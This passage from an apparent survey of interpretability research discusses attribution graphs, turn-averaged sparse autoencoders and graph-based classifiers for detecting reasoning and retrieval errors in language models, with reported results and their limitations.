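Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited graphs counted as new before any filtering. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations changed on prompts about related facts that the edit should not have affected, and kept only features whose change exceeded the 99th percentile of these changes. This reduced the share to 14%. Any comparison of two broad graphs needs a similar baseline, because many small differences would arise even without a meaningful change.

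For each of 24 edits, they tested the selected features by patching the top 5% together in the unedited model. Without the filter, this raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally without the filter (42.4 and 41.3), but with the filter, influence alone suppressed it more (35.3 against 24.8). The comparison is therefore more useful for finding what supports the new answer than what supported the old one.

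Some differences came from the editing procedure. A few hard-to-interpret features appeared after many unrelated edits, and two of them were in the layers that MEMIT had altered. Friedman and Song suspect that these features respond to the edit itself. The transcoder also fit the edited model less well, with the replacement score falling by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact.

Without editing the model, a researcher could compare graphs from before and after a user challenges an answer. Measuring how much the features change after a neutral message would be the equivalent of the filter.

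### Features for a whole turn

Long conversations make graphs broad because every token has its own features. With 128 active features per token, a reply of 500 tokens can produce 64,000 feature nodes at a single layer. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce this to 128 by training a sparse autoencoder on the average internal vector of a turn $T$, meaning one message from the user or the model:

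$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

A feature with strength 1 on all 100 tokens of a reply has an average strength of 1, while a feature with strength 10 on only one token has an average strength of 0.1. The average therefore preserves properties such as topic and style but loses most information about individual words.

The turn-averaged autoencoder reconstructs averages well but single tokens poorly. On a scale where always outputting zero gives an error of 1, its errors were 0.097 on averages and 1.799 on single tokens. A standard autoencoder's errors were 0.355 and 0.162, respectively. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version, in which half of the features must reconstruct the average and the full set must reconstruct each token. Its errors were 0.116 and 0.167, so one dictionary can reconstruct both fairly well.

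In one example, the assistant had wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9. The correct answer is 88. One of the active turn-averaged features was labelled as incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The standard features covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake.

This doesn't necessarily mean the model had detected its error. Der and colleagues chose the example by hand, and the feature might respond to a type of puzzle that models usually get wrong. Replacing 95 with 88 and checking whether the feature stays active would help tell these explanations apart.

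Der and colleagues also build attribution graphs from features averaged over each turn, with a node for each active feature in each turn and layer. Such a graph could help identify which earlier message influenced a revised answer. It is less suited to tracing the revision itself, because an average ignores order. A reply that changes from 24 to 48 could have nearly the same average as one that changes from 48 to 24. It would be more practical to use the turn-level graph to find the important message, then build an ordinary graph for the token where the answer changes.

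### Predicting wrong reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used graphs as data for a classifier. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems step by step. For each step, they built a graph from transcoder features and kept only the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence.

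The classifier received three kinds of information about each graph:

- overall statistics, such as the number of features, the probability of the most likely token and the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is
- the strength and influence of the nodes, and how many were active in each layer
- the graph's shape, such as its density, path lengths and most connected nodes

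The baselines included measures of the model's confidence and classifiers trained on its internal vectors. The table gives each method's chance of ranking a random wrong step above a random correct one; guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the graph classifier also flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Steps that were wrong | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Correct steps flagged |
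|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the baselines missed, but are still far from a practical error detector. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong, and catching 114 of them would also flag around 3,700 correct steps.

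The patterns also transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, and one trained on logic scored 44.4%, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together gave 70.6%, about the same as training on GSM8K alone. A single classifier can therefore learn several patterns, but these results show no sign of a general pattern for mistakes.

Shape seemed to matter least. On arithmetic, the score fell from 92.5% to 90.9% without the shape measures, to 89.6% without the overall statistics, and to 88.3% without the node measures. The losses are small because the three groups overlap, just as ablating one of several redundant units may have little effect. The test therefore doesn't show how well shape alone would predict errors.

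Zhao and colleagues built each graph at the last token of a completed step, so it traces the prediction of what comes next. It doesn't directly trace the wrong number or operation that the model had already written, which makes the graphs harder to treat as explanations.

When they built the graph just before each step instead of after it, the score fell to 86.0% on arithmetic but rose slightly to 70.3% on GSM8K. The classifier may therefore partly detect that a difficult step is coming. Problem length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the method kept its advantage on arithmetic problems with the same number of operations.

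Two interventions come closer to explaining particular errors. In the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the signal to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the correct answer of 147. In the other case, they corrected a mistake with a minus sign by amplifying a multiplication feature.

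These are two selected examples, and suppressing a multiplication feature would probably discourage multiplication whether or not multiplying was a mistake. The first intervention shows that the feature helped cause the wrong choice, but not why the feature was so active, which would explain why the model got the order of operations wrong.

### Correct answers with broad graphs

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, found that wrong answers tended to have narrower attribution graphs than correct ones, which is evidence against treating broad attribution as a sign of failure. They studied questions that require a model to combine information from several retrieved documents, using 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three datasets.

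Their graphs start with transcoder features, then add up the attributions at each token so that the nodes are tokens. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections per token and less concentration on a single token. The researchers measured concentration by the highest PageRank score in each graph. PageRank gives a node a high score when other high-scoring nodes link to it, and the scores in a graph add up to 1.

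Some of this could come from the size of the graphs, since each of 50 equally important tokens scores 0.02, but each of 100 scores only 0.01. However, correct answers also had denser graphs, and larger graphs would normally be less dense if each token kept the same number of connections, so size alone is unlikely to explain every difference. The correct and incorrect answers were also to different questions, so the graphs may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

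A neural network trained on the graphs predicted whether an answer was correct 11.5% more accurately, on average, than the model did when asked to judge its own answer. As with the reasoning steps, this shows that the graphs contain useful information, but not that their shape made the answers right or wrong.

Guo and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by changing the model's attention. In the early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the retrieved documents. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer the model was writing. On 667 questions with both relevant and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This supports their view that the model sometimes relies on documents before it has processed the question properly. It is weaker evidence about breadth,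 because they did not change how widely attribution was spread in isolation from other factors.

Breadth among tokens also differs from breadth among features. If 200 features on one token each contribute 0.05, a transcoder graph has a participation ratio of 200, but a token graph has a ratio of 1. Guo and colleagues' results therefore aren't directly comparable with the breadth of a graph whose nodes are features.

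### Errors that depend on a few tokens

A wrong answer can also have a very concentrated graph. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* includes a MATH problem where most of the attribution went to the token that marks the start of every text. Each node in that study's graphs is the whole internal vector for one token at one layer, and the edges come from relevance propagation. One node can therefore combine the contributions of many features.

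Heavy credit for the start marker isn't a reliable sign of error. Attention heads often give the first token a lot of weight regardless of the text, and the study examined only failures, so there are no correct answers for comparison. The MATH example was also more extreme than usual. In 23 failures that the input tokens alone did not explain, the marker's contribution averaged about 15% of the size of all the others in early layers and 27–36% in later ones. In another MATH failure, the marker slightly favoured the correct token.

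Many of the errors depended on only a few input tokens. In a test of 60 failures, hiding an average of 1.7 high-ranking tokens was enough to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. The test did not require the model to choose the right token instead, so some of these changes may have come from damaging the prompt.

The selection of cases also favoured simple explanations. The researchers kept only failures that could be corrected by replacing a single output token, which made up between 17% and 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Errors that build up over several steps were less likely to qualify.

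Even with these simpler cases, two annotators did not always agree on whether the attributions explained the error. At first they agreed in only 47–71% of cases on three benchmarks. After they discussed their criteria, agreement reached 88% on a new set of coding problems.

Sorting the graphs automatically did not produce clear types of failure either. The researchers grouped the 23 harder cases twice, once by how attribution built up from layer to layer and once by whether it came from the start marker, other tokens or the final position. The two groupings agreed no more than expected by chance.
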